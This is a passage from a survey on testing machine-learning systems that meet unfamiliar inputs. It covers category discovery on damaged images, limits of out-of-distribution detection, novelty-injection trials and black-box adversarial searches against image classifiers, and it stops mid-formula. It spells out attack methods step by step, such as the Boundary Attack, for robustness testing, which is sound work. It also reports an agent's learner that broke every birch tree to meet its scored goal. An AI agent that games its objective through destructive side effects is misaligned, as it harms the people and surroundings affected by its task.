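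SimGCD, a standard discovery method, lost between 14.5 and 37.6 points of matched accuracy across five datasets. HiLo, a method designed for changes in visual style, did little better on most of them. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, averaged over nine kinds of damage, and includes Wang's own method, Robust-GCD.

| Matched accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Clean, known | Clean, novel | Damaged, known | Damaged, novel | Overall |
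|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 76.1% | 48.5% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 51.8% |
| HiLo | 76.4% | 59.0% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Robust-GCD | 81.9% | 67.6% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 71.6% |

SimGCD scores 51.8 per cent overall but fails almost completely on damaged images of known categories. A tester who knows which images are damaged can find this failure by scoring them separately, again using only the group assignments.

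The damage also affected how SimGCD grouped clean images. If it had misplaced every damaged image but grouped the clean ones as well as before, its accuracy would have been three quarters of what it was without any damage. Its actual accuracy on the novel categories of CIFAR-100 was 22.8 points lower than that.

Wang traced the problem to the groups themselves. Labelled images define the known categories, but a novel category depends entirely on which unlabelled images resemble one another. In SimGCD's starting network, every noisy image from a novel category had another noisy image as its nearest neighbour. After training, SimGCD put none of these noisy images in the group that held most of the clean images of the same category, in effect treating noisy images as separate categories.

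Robust-GCD estimates what sort of damage the unlabelled images have by comparing them with a library of artificial damage. It applies the closest match to copies of the labelled images, keeps their labels, and trains on these copies too. In a test with noise, this step alone raised accuracy on damaged images of known categories from 2.6 to 61.0 per cent, but accuracy on damaged images of novel categories fell from 8.2 per cent to zero. Wang attributes this to the system placing those images in known categories. A test on known categories alone would have missed the fall. Adding damaged copies of the images that the system had most confidently placed in novel groups raised accuracy on the damaged novel images to 36.8 per cent.

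### Scores over repeated discovery

A system used on the road encounters new kinds of objects one after another. Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, simulated this by training a system on labelled images from half the categories of CIFAR-100 and introducing the other half over ten sessions. Each session included unlabelled images of both old and new categories, and the system could not store images from earlier sessions.

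To avoid committing to early guesses, the method puts any image that could plausibly belong to several categories into a temporary category until the system can place it more reliably. Even so, overall accuracy fell from 85.6 per cent after the first session to 71.2 after the fifth and 54.9 after the tenth. The accuracy of an earlier method, Happy, fell from 85.2 to 52.9 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, another image collection, the new method's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 47.4 per cent.

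These figures don't measure forgetting alone. By the tenth session the system had to distinguish all 100 categories, nearly twice as many as at the start, which lowers the score even if the system forgets nothing. The number of categories is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since ProtoGCD reached 81.9 per cent on the same 100. But ProtoGCD had labels for 80 of them and could train on all its images at once.

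A tester could separate the two effects by making a frozen copy of the system after each session and giving every copy the same images from the original categories. If the tester compares the copies only on those categories, a decline can't come from the growing list. Xiong and colleagues point out that mistakes can also build up. A system that files a moose under cars in one session may learn from that wrong label in the next, and it has little chance to correct the mistake without the old images, so a good score after the first session is weak evidence of how well the system will do after the tenth.

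### What counts as a mistake

Two new road systems sort the same 50 cars, 30 moose and 20 deer. The first puts the cars and the deer in their own groups but splits the moose into a group of 18 bulls and a group of 12 cows. The second puts the deer in their own group and 18 moose in another, but groups the other 12 moose with the cars. Both have a matched accuracy of 88 per cent. The one-to-one rule lets only the larger moose group count as moose, so the first system's 12 cows count as errors, just as the 12 moose among the cars do in the second.

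A driver would much prefer the system that separates bulls from cows. To tell the two systems apart, the tester has to look at the full table of groups and categories, which can also be built from the assignments alone. But splitting can do harm. In *TALON*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe "category explosion", in which one real category breaks up into many groups. If every moose starts a new group, the system has learned nothing about moose that it could apply to the next one. Matched accuracy falls with either kind of split, so the tester has to decide whether the extra groups follow a useful distinction.

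Using this score also means treating the human categories as correct. In the terms of Mahran's theory, the labels give the tester one partition of the inputs, and the score measures how closely the system's groups agree with it. A road system that sorted animals by size, with moose and horses in one group and foxes and hares in another, might brake sensibly and still score badly. A high score also does not rule out a Clever Hans effect, in which the groups match the labels for the wrong reason.

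Another difficulty is that researchers often tell the system how many categories to find. Mishra and colleagues supplied the number in their main experiments, then repeated them with an estimate. To get the estimate, they tried different numbers of groups and kept the one that separated the groups best, which doesn't require labels. They estimated 27 novel categories for CIFAR-100 when there were 50, and PACT's accuracy on those categories fell from 24.6 to 19.6 per cent. For the damaged ImageNet pictures, they estimated 113 when there were 500. With the 500 known categories, the system then had 613 groups for 1,000 categories. Each group can match only one category, so if all categories are equally common, the system could not score above 61.3 per cent however it grouped the images.

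On clean images, Ma and colleagues estimated the total number of categories much more closely. They got exactly 100 for CIFAR-100 and 211 for a set of 200 bird species. Their method trains a system briefly before making the estimate, and the length of that training affects the result. For CIFAR-100, the estimate was 89 after one pass through the images, 100 after three and 120 after six. They used three passes for every dataset, but someone with unlabelled images of moose and deer couldn't check that choice without knowing the true number of categories.

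Wu and colleagues do not set the number of categories in advance. Their system starts a new category whenever an image's similarity to every existing prototype falls below a set threshold. This threshold largely determines how many categories appear, so a tester should vary it and check whether the same groups still form.

In these benchmarks, a "novel" category is one the system has no name or label for, but the underlying network may have seen many examples of it. CLIP learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, which very probably included moose. A good score on such categories shows that the system can group things without being told their names. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle something truly new, such as Dietterich's one-wheeled electric board.

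Finally, researchers choose the kinds of damage in advance, and a method can come to depend on that list. Wang's main experiments use only damage from Robust-GCD's library of 18 kinds. In a separate test, he used glass blur, which he had left out of the library. On CIFAR-100, the closest match the system found was a slight change in brightness, which barely alters an image. Its accuracy on damaged images of known categories was 2.6 per cent, compared with an average of 61.0 on damage from the library, and was about the same as SimGCD's 2.9.

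Robust-GCD can also construct a new kind of damage when nothing in the library fits. This raised the figure to only 4.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, but from zero to 47.8 per cent on the bird pictures. To learn how a discovery system will cope with an Alberta winter, a tester should therefore keep some kinds of damage secret from its developers and include photographs of real snow.

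## Testing responses to unfamiliar kinds of input

Matched accuracy measures how well a system sorts new kinds of thing once it has collected many examples of them, so it does not apply to a car encountering its first moose. A tester has to measure separately whether the car detects that the animal is unfamiliar and whether it avoids the animal. A car can brake for any large obstacle without detecting that this one is unfamiliar, or it can log an object as unfamiliar and still drive into it.

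### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Systems that detect unfamiliar inputs usually compute an anomaly score, a number that measures how much an input differs from familiar ones. A classifier can base the score on its confidence in its best answer, so an image labelled "car" with confidence 0.51 scores higher than one with 0.99. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, can use the rebuilding error, which tends to be larger for kinds of images it wasn't trained on. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to items that end up alone after a few splits.

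The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of novel inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of novel images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. If 100 of 1,000 images are novel, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If only 10 are novel, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

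A tester with a labelled set of moose photographs can count how many trigger an alarm. But someone has to find and label those photographs first, which is hard when nobody knows what new things the cameras have picked up.

### Estimating detection without labels

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to estimate the detection rate without labelling any novel items. The tester needs a clean set of only familiar kinds, and an unlabelled mixture in which a share α of the items are novel. For the road system, the clean set could be photographs of cars from the old region, and the mixture could be a week of footage from the new one.

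Choose a threshold, and let F_clean, F_novel and F_mix be the shares of familiar, novel and mixed items that score at or below it. Since the mixture is part familiar and part novel,

F_mix = (1 − α)F_clean + αF_novel.

The tester can measure F_mix and F_clean, and rearranging gives the share of novel items that the system misses:

F_novel = (F_mix − (1 − α)F_clean) / α.

In a mixture of 1,000 images with α = 0.1, 900 images are familiar and 100 are novel. The threshold is set so that 95 per cent of clean images score at or below it, so about 855 of the familiar images should do the same. If 865 images in the mixture score at or below the threshold, that leaves 10 novel ones. The formula gives the same proportion: (0.865 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 0.10. The system therefore flags 90 per cent of the novel images at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the tester can calculate this without identifying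 which images are novel.

To set a threshold, Liu and colleagues repeat the calculation at every score in the data. They choose the highest threshold that keeps the estimated share of misses within the target, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

The weak point is the division by α. If ten more of the 1,000 images had happened to score low, the estimated share of misses would have doubled to 20 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the mixture were novel, the same ten images would move the estimate by 100 percentage points, so it could easily come out below zero or above 100 per cent. Errors in the clean set add to the problem. For the guarantee to hold, each set must have more than this many items:

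n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)².

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is the allowance for sampling error. A tester who sets a target miss rate of 5 per cent for novel items, allows another 5 percentage points for sampling error, and wants 95 per cent confidence needs about 315,000 images in each set when α is 0.1 and about 35 million when α is 0.01.

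The formula gives a cautious estimate of how many items are needed. In 100 trials on artificial data, with α at 0.1 and a target of 98 per cent detection, sets of 10,000 items gave an average detection rate of 97.5 per cent. The formula would have required about 860,000 items to guarantee the rate that 95 of those trials achieved. But detection also fell in practice when novel items were rarer. With α at 0.01, it averaged 93 per cent for sets of 10,000 and 71 per cent for sets of 100, which contained one novel item on average.

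Testers seldom know α exactly. The guarantee still holds if they overestimate it, provided novel items tend to score higher than familiar ones. Using 0.12 in the example raises the estimated share of misses to 24 per cent, so the algorithm lowers the threshold, which can cause many more false alarms. On standard datasets, overstating α by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. Understating α is worse because it hides misses. With 0.08, the estimate falls below zero, and a threshold that misses a tenth of the novel images seems to miss none.

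The detection guarantee holds even for a useless detector. If the scores were random, the algorithm would still catch 95 per cent of novel items by flagging 95 per cent of all items. The detector's quality is therefore measured by its false-alarm rate, which ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent across six datasets.

Liu and colleagues assume that future novel items come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. The share of novel items can change, but their kinds and relative proportions must stay the same. Suppose that 90 of the 100 novel images showed moose, all of which the system flagged, and 10 showed deer, all of which it missed. The estimate of 90 per cent is correct for that region, but the rate would be 50 per cent where deer are as common as moose. Nor does the estimate show whether the system would flag Dietterich's one-wheeled electric board. Liu and colleagues add that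 a guarantee of this kind makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose items that score low.

### When familiar things change as well

The calculation also requires the familiar items in the mixture to score as they did in the clean set. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves what a tester loses when this assumption may be false and no items are labelled.

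Suppose 5 per cent of cars exceeded the threshold in the old region, and 14.5 per cent of all images exceed it in the new one. A tenth of the new images might show moose, whose scores match those of the oddest 5 per cent of cars. Alternatively, there might be no moose, and snow has made more of the cars look odd. The scores would be the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the scores will set the same threshold.

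If the procedure has to keep false alarms to 5 per cent in the snow case, it can flag only 5 of every 14.5 images above the old threshold. In the moose case it then catches about 34 per cent of the moose, whereas the old threshold would have caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate. In general, if f is the permitted false-alarm rate, no procedure can guarantee catching more than a fraction f / (α + f(1 − α)) of the moose, though it may do better when the moose look less like odd cars. A person could also tell which case it is by looking at a few dozen flagged images.

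### Learning from familiar examples alone

Developers often have to build a detector for novel inputs before they have any examples of them, even unlabelled ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this can work. Out-of-distribution detection means telling novel inputs from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues call it learnable if some training method approaches the best available rule as familiar examples accumulate, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions in a stated collection.

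No training method can learn the best rule for detecting novel inputs under every possible distribution, because familiar and novel inputs can overlap. For example, a dark shape in fog might be a car or a moose. If moose are rare, the best rule treats the shape as a car, and if they are common, the best rule flags it as novel. The training data contain no moose in either case, so they give the training method no way to choose between the rules.

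Even when new kinds of input don't overlap with familiar ones, a detector can still miss them. Any finite set of car photographs leaves gaps between the examples, and a new kind of thing may fall into one of them. For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of possibilities has about 7,400 digits, and a proof of learnability doesn't guarantee that a practical number of examples will be enough. Prospects for detection are better when the new images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

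The difficulty remains if a tester scores only the ranking, meaning the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for that measure in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They advise against expecting any detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful view by using a weaker definition of learnability. Under this definition, the training method stops by itself once it has enough examples, but nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough for every case.

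| What the developer may assume | Learnable without a limit stated in advance? | Learnable with one? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than some known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one of the two varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
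| No overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a region without dents or holes | Yes | No |

The gap in the second row allows a simple detector that accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It can't miss a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. For the road system, the detector needs a measure of distance under which every moose is more than τ from every car, and nobody can check this condition for kinds of object that have never been seen.

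Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that detectors do well on benchmarks partly because benchmark data have convenient properties of this sort. If so, a high detection rate on one set of novel kinds of input is weak evidence about the next set, unless the tester has reason to think the next set has the same gap.

*Learning to Test* (2026) considers a tester who has records of a system in familiar conditions and knows which new conditions it will face, but has no records from those conditions. If enough of the new conditions lie outside the old ones, two systems can match on every record even though only one will behave acceptably in the new conditions. A test with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the good system then has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting the bad one. The tester needs either an assumption that links the old conditions to the new or a trial in the new conditions.

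### Changing the world during a task

In a novelty-injection experiment, the tester measures a system's performance in ordinary conditions, then changes an object, a rule or the behaviour of another actor without warning and keeps measuring. The results show how long the system takes to report the change, how far its performance drops, and how much of the lost performance it recovers.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme of such experiments called SAIL-ON (Science of AI and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's eight levels of novelty, which range from new objects, actions and relations to new rules, goals and events. In the paper's example, an AI agent sends simulated fighter jets to destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. When the missiles'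 range increases, the agent doesn't detect the change and keeps sending jets, which the launchers shoot down.

In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (2024), Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated world modelled on Minecraft. The agent had to gather materials and build a pogo stick while a rival competed for the same materials. Each run had 50 episodes. A novelty appeared at a random point after 5 to 20 of them, so the agent couldn't do well by reporting one at a fixed time. A run counted as a correct detection only if the agent reported a novelty after the change and not before it.

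The evaluators also ran a control agent that had no means of handling novelty. It scored within 15 per cent of the main agent before the changes but much worse after them. Without such a control, evaluators can't tell whether an agent succeeded after a change because it handled the novelty or because any agent would have succeeded.

The basic version of the main agent planned with explicit symbols and rules. In other versions, Goel and colleagues added a learned model of how other actors behave, a component that learns by trial and error when planning fails, or both. They also tested detection by a vision network alone.

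| Version of the agent | Runs with correct detection | Runs with a false alarm before the change | Average delay in episodes | Episodes after the change in which the agent reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 83.3% | 3.2% | 0.69 | 64.4% |
| With model of other actors | 86.1% | 6.1% | 0.58 | 64.0% |
| With trial-and-error learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 0.76 | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 0.39 | 61.9% |
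| Vision network alone | 56.6% | 34.1% | 3.44 | not measured |

The version that detected changes best also coped with them worst. Goel and colleagues suggest that the two additions interfered with each other. When the learner experimented, other actors responded, the model of those actors flagged their responses as new, and the agent investigated them instead of building its pogo stick. However, the differences are small, and the researchers ran the full set of experiments only once for each version.

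They also found that small error rates add up over many episodes. An agent that raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of episodes will raise at least one in about 64 per cent of 50-episode runs. In three runs without any change, the version that modelled other actors raised false alarms in 3 of 150 episodes, which spoiled two of the three runs.

Averaging performance over all the episodes after a change combines the initial drop with the later recovery. An agent that fails completely for ten episodes and then performs perfectly for thirty has the same average as one that performs at three quarters of its normal level throughout. For a car, the first pattern might mean ten collisions, so a tester should look at performance episode by episode.

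These figures come from a planner with a few learned parts in a world of blocks, and agents built on large language models may behave quite differently. In more recent work on images, such as Mishra and colleagues' test combining snow with moose, the system only has to group pictures, so the results can't show whether it would fail to cope with unfamiliar input while carrying out a task.

### Noticing without coping, and the reverse

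Chadwick and colleagues propose a scoring scheme that pairs a win with accurate detection of the novelty, and a failed mission with no detection. Goel and colleagues' results show why detection and task success need separate scores. When the change affected relations between things, the basic planner detected it in 96.3 per cent of runs but reached its goal in only 48.4 per cent of the episodes that followed. When the change affected the actions of other actors, the planner detected it in only 61.1 per cent of runs but reached its goal 94.4 per cent of the time.

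In one case, the rival began to mine diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The planner never detected this, but the agent happened to mine diamonds early anyway and did well. In another, the usual way of collecting rubber from a tree tap stopped working, and the agent had to break the tap instead. It detected the failure and tried its recovery routines, but none of them included breaking the tap. It succeeded only on the rare occasions when the rival happened to cut down the tree, because the agent then broke the tap to move it.

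Some changes can be detected only if the system does something that reveals them. In one variant, the rival was willing to trade but behaved as usual unless the agent approached it, and the model of other actors never detected the change. A tester who gets no alarm should check whether the system ever did anything that would have revealed a change.

Reaching the goal doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour either. When the evaluators added birch trees that yielded no rubber, the trial-and-error learner learned to break every birch in the area, which forced the planner to use oaks. This solved the problem as scored, but destroying the birches might be unacceptable in a real forest.

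A system can also learn a new kind of object without being able to detect that it is new. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2022), in *Detecting and Accommodating Novel Types and Concepts in an Embodied Simulation Environment*, trained a network to recognise three simple objects from how they behaved when stacked, then added six more one at a time. The network reached 90 per cent accuracy on all nine, about the same as a network trained on all nine from the start. But the researchers specified when each new kind was introduced, and they treated detection as a separate problem.

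### Novelties that nobody listed

In all these experiments, someone thought of each novelty before the test. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, explain why this might matter. They start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can express in probabilities, and uncertainty, which they can't. For example, before anyone had conceived of the wheel, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention.

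Lehman and colleagues argue that most research on robustness prepares systems for changes the experimenter has anticipated. Training hard against those changes may make a system more brittle against others, because it comes to depend on everything else staying the same. This criticism of training also applies to tests. Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing new missile ranges from bell curves centred on 50, 55 and 60 kilometres. Coping with all three shows that an agent is ready for longer-range missiles, but it is little evidence that the agent could handle a weapon nobody has described.

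Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who thought Knight's distinction invalid because people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Even if he was right, assigning a probability to "something not on the list" doesn't give a tester a specific object to place in front of a car.

A partial answer is to have people other than the developers write the list of novelties and keep it secret. An independent team ran the evaluations for Goel and colleagues, and the developers knew only 216 of the 288 novelties. Keeping the rest secret stopped them from tailoring the agent to the whole test, even unintentionally. The published averages combine the known and secret novelties, so they don't show how the full agent did on the secret ones.

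Goel and colleagues set the vision network's threshold on novelties they knew about, so that 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. It then detected 66.5 per cent of the novel episodes, with a false-alarm rate of 19.4 per cent. On novelties designed by an outside team, it detected 84.9 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rose to 29.5 per cent. Testing only on the developers' own list would therefore have underestimated both rates. The outside team's novelties seem to have been easier to spot, and some of the ordinary episodes looked more unusual than those the network had processed before.

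Secret lists narrow the gap that worries Lehman and colleagues but do not close it. The developers did not know the novelties, but the evaluators still had to imagine them, and they worked in the same simulated world. A stricter test would be to freeze a copy of the system and wait for new kinds of input to appear. If a new kind of vehicle comes on the market a year later, neither the developers nor the evaluators can have planned for it. This test is slow and covers only the novelties that happen to appear.

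Lehman and colleagues also count a system as robust if it fails gracefully when it can't succeed, and graceful failure is easier to test. Their example is an aeroplane that carries more fuel than it needs. The extra fuel helps in many emergencies, and nobody has to predict which one will occur. The equivalent for a car is to slow down and leave room to stop. A tester can record whether it does this for every novelty on the list, including when it can't identify what is in front of it.

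## Searching for inputs that cause failure

A tester can start from an input the system handles correctly and have a program look for a similar one that the system gets wrong. In this directed search, the program uses the system's response to each query to help choose the next input. Researchers developed many of these methods for image classifiers. They call the search an attack and the altered image an adversarial example.

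The program gets more information from each query if the system returns scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based searches, which use the system's confidence in each answer, as generally stronger than decision-based searches, which use only the chosen label. Both are limited to a certain number of queries.

### Following the scores

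Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" with confidence 0.60, and the tester wants to lower that score with the smallest possible change to the photograph. The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the tester should change the photograph in the opposite direction. A black-box tester has to estimate the gradient, because calculating it requires the network's weights.

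Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, did this by adding a small random change to the image, subtracting the same change from the original, and comparing the two scores. With n queries, which make n/2 such pairs, the estimate is

g ≈ (2/n) Σ u_i × [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] / (2σ), summed over i = 1, …, n/2.

Here x is the image, F its score, u_i a random direction and σ a small number that sets the size of the change. The fraction is the slope of the score along u_i.

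In an image with only two pixels, brightening both by σ = 0.1 might give a score of 0.62 and darkening both 0.58, a slope of 0.2 along (1, 1). Brightening the first and darkening the second gives 0.57, and the reverse gives 0.63, a slope of −0.3 along (1, −1). Averaging 0.2 × (1, 1) and −0.3 × (1, −1) gives the estimate (−0.05, 0.25). To lower the score, the program should therefore darken the second pixel and slightly brighten the first. It then repeats the estimate from the new image, staying within a set distance of the original.

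The program can make far fewer queries at each step than a real image has pixels, so it estimates only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions it tries. Ilyas and colleagues found that this partial estimate was enough to find such failures. For 1,000 test images from each of two collections, they searched for changes that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label without moving any pixel value by more than 5 per cent of its range. The search succeeded on 99.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, with an average of 4,910 queries, and on 99.2 per cent of the ImageNet images, which span 1,000 categories, with an average of 24,780. An earlier method could need millions of queries for one ImageNet image.

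Those changes may not work from a different viewpoint, which matters for a moving car. In a smaller test on ten images, Ilyas and colleagues looked for changes that would still work when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees. They allowed changes twice as large, and the search took an average of 3.8 million queries per image.

### Searching with decisions only

A tester who sees only the final label can't measure a slope, because most small changes leave the label as it was. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by starting from an image the system already gets wrong. Their Boundary Attack works as follows:

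1. Start from an image with a wrong label, which can be random noise.
2. Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back and try another direction.

The program moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers, getting closer to the original input as it goes. If about half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. If far fewer do, the program shortens its steps. It stops when it can't get any closer to the original.

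This method can succeed where a score-based search fails. Brendel and colleagues point out that some training methods flatten the scores around familiar images, and that adding randomness to a network makes the slopes of its scores hard to estimate. In both cases, misclassified images may remain nearby.

### What a search result proves

The safe distance of an image is the largest distance within which no change alters the system's response. If a search finds a failure at distance d, the safe distance is at most d, so if one search finds a failure at distance 3 and another at 1.2, the safe distance is at most 1.2. But if a third search finds nothing within distance 1, the safe distance could still be 0.1, because the search may have missed a failure. Random sampling can instead support claims about how common failures are, which need their own statistics.

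By the same reasoning, the share of test images on which a search fails is an upper limit on the share that are robust. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, revised February 2026) shows how loose that limit can be. It compares more than a dozen black-box searches against ImageNet classifiers, with each colour value allowed to change by at most 4 steps out of 255. The strongest search, Square, alters random square patches and uses the classifier's scores to decide which changes to keep. Its success rate was 79 per cent against an ordinary network and 16 per cent against one of the same design after adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed images.

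The table compares two of these searches with AutoAttack, a standard set of searches designed for testers with full internal access. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are large networks with some of the strongest defences available.

| Defended network | AutoAttack (internals) | Square (scores) | SignFlip (decisions only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
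| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

A tester who used only the SignFlip attack would report that Swin-L kept its answer on 98 per cent of images. For the same network, the figure is 91 per cent with Square and 74 per cent with AutoAttack. Even 74 per cent is an upper limit on its robustness, because a stronger attack might find more failures.

Allowing a search more queries doesn't reliably make it much more successful. In one test on a defended network, doubling the number of queries raised one search's success rate from 13.8 to 14.1 per cent and another's from 32.7 to 37.8 per cent. Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible, though a gain of five percentage points could matter to a tester.

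A search's success rate can depend heavily on its method. The BASES search designs changes to an image using substitute networks that the tester owns, then uses the target's responses to decide how much weight to give each substitute. With ordinary substitutes, it succeeded on 1.3 per cent of images against Swin-L. When Djilani and colleagues used defended networks as substitutes, the rate rose to 12.6 per cent.

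Brendel and colleagues warned in 2017 that weak searches had led to premature claims of robustness. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others then defeat it with a stronger search.

Djilani and colleagues interpret the low success rates more favourably. They argue that adversarial training is an effective baseline defence for systems that outsiders can only query, and that networks which withstand AutoAttack usually withstand black-box searches too. One exception was a system that combined a defended network with an ordinary one. It did best against AutoAttack but worse than the other top systems against black-box searches.

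The low rates are direct evidence about attackers who have the same access and use today's methods, but poor evidence that failures don't exist. The tester needs to know whether failures exist if fog or a dirty lens could cause one without any attacker.

The number of failures can also be misleading. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) counts both the failures and the kinds of confusion among them. With three categories, there are six possible confusions, such as mistaking a moose for a car. A developer learns less from a hundred failures of that one kind than from ten spread over all six.

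Downing and Bultan also try not to count label changes that should happen, such as one partway between a moose and a deer. They draw a sphere of fixed radius around each labelled image and search only on its surface, where failures are more likely than near the centre. They don't count a sample as a failure if it also lies inside the sphere of an image with a different label, because the correct label is then unclear.

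### When nobody knows the right group

A test oracle is the means by which a tester decides whether a response is right. In a search around a labelled photograph, the oracle is the original label, which the tester assumes still holds after a small change. A system that discovers categories has no such label, so if it puts an animal in group 17, there may be no agreed answer to compare that with. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *METTLE*, add that the right answer can depend on the user, since people disagree about which things are similar and have different uses for the groups.

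Metamorphic testing checks a relation between several responses, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them. Xie and colleagues illustrate it with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of an angle x, but sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). The program is faulty if its values for the two differ by more than rounding error.

For learned systems, many relations are less certain than that. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) lists 21 of them and distinguishes necessary properties from merely expected ones. Breaking an expected relation may mean only that the system doesn't suit the user's purpose.

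Suppose the tester of the road system expects an animal to stay in the same group when the light changes. The tester gives a frozen copy of the system 50 daytime photographs of animals, 30 of moose and 20 of deer. The copy puts the moose in group 17 and the deer in group 9. The tester then darkens every photograph to resemble dusk and submits it again. Twelve moose move to group 23, and the other animals stay in their original groups. Xie and colleagues measure such changes by the share of items that aren't in the expected group, here 12 out of 50, or 24 per cent. The tester can calculate this without knowing which animals are moose.

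The result shows that the groups depend on the light, but not whether group 17 or group 23 is the better place for those twelve animals. The relation itself can also be wrong, because the system should respond differently if the tester darkens a photograph until the moose disappears. The tester therefore has to fix the range of lighting in advance, as with the domain in Freiesleben and Grote's definition.

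A system that puts every image in one group always passes this test, because no image can change groups. To catch it, the tester needs a relation that requires the system to treat some images differently. One of the 11 relations that Xie and colleagues propose involves adding an item far from all the others. The existing items should keep their groups, and the new one should get its own group or none. The road tester could add a photograph of a hot-air balloon. The one-group system would put it with the moose and fail.

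But a system that puts balloons in one group and everything else in another passes both tests. Each additional relation rules out some bad systems, but no fixed list is sure to rule out all of them. Testing also still partly depends on an oracle, because someone had to decide that a balloon is unlike a moose, though that is easier than deciding how all the animals should be grouped.

Another relation is that the order in which images arrive shouldn't affect the groups. To check this on a road system that keeps learning, the tester resets the system, presents the same images in a new order, and pairs the groups from the two runs. The system might group moose with cars if twenty car images come before the first moose, but put moose in a separate group if the moose images come first.

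Xie and colleagues tested six standard clustering methods on artificial points that formed clearly separate groups. They ran 100 trials for each relation and counted a trial as a violation if any point ended up in an unexpected group. The table shows three of the methods. Agglomerative clustering repeatedly merges the two closest groups, while farthest-first traversal picks the point farthest from the existing centres as the next centre.

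| Share of trials with a violation | k-means | Agglomerative | Farthest-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the points | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Rotating the coordinates | 57% | 47% | 91% |
| Adding a distant point | 11% | 0% | 92% |

The rotation result is the most surprising, because rotating all the points leaves the distances between them unchanged. For k-means and farthest-first, reordering had no effect when the researchers kept the same starting centres, so its earlier effect came from the choice of centres. But an outside tester may not be able to control the starting centres, and real photographs seldom form groups as distinct as these.

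A metamorphic relation can also guide a search. The Boundary Attack needs only a yes-or-no test for each image, and that test can be whether the image's group has changed. The tester can therefore search for the smallest change that moves an image of a moose out of group 17, even though nobody has defined what group 17 should contain.

### Searching in simulation

Testing a self-driving car on a single photograph can't show how it behaves over the ten seconds before it reaches a moose. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that run the whole system in a simulator. A search program chooses a series of disturbances, such as errors in the moose's sensed position, and the simulator computes what happens. Finding a series that makes the system break a safety rule is called falsification.

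Random disturbances rarely cause a good system to fail, and a bare pass gives no hint of where to look next. The program therefore needs a number that shows how close each run came to failure. For the rule "always stay at least 2 metres from an animal", this margin is

margin = min over t of (d_t − 2),

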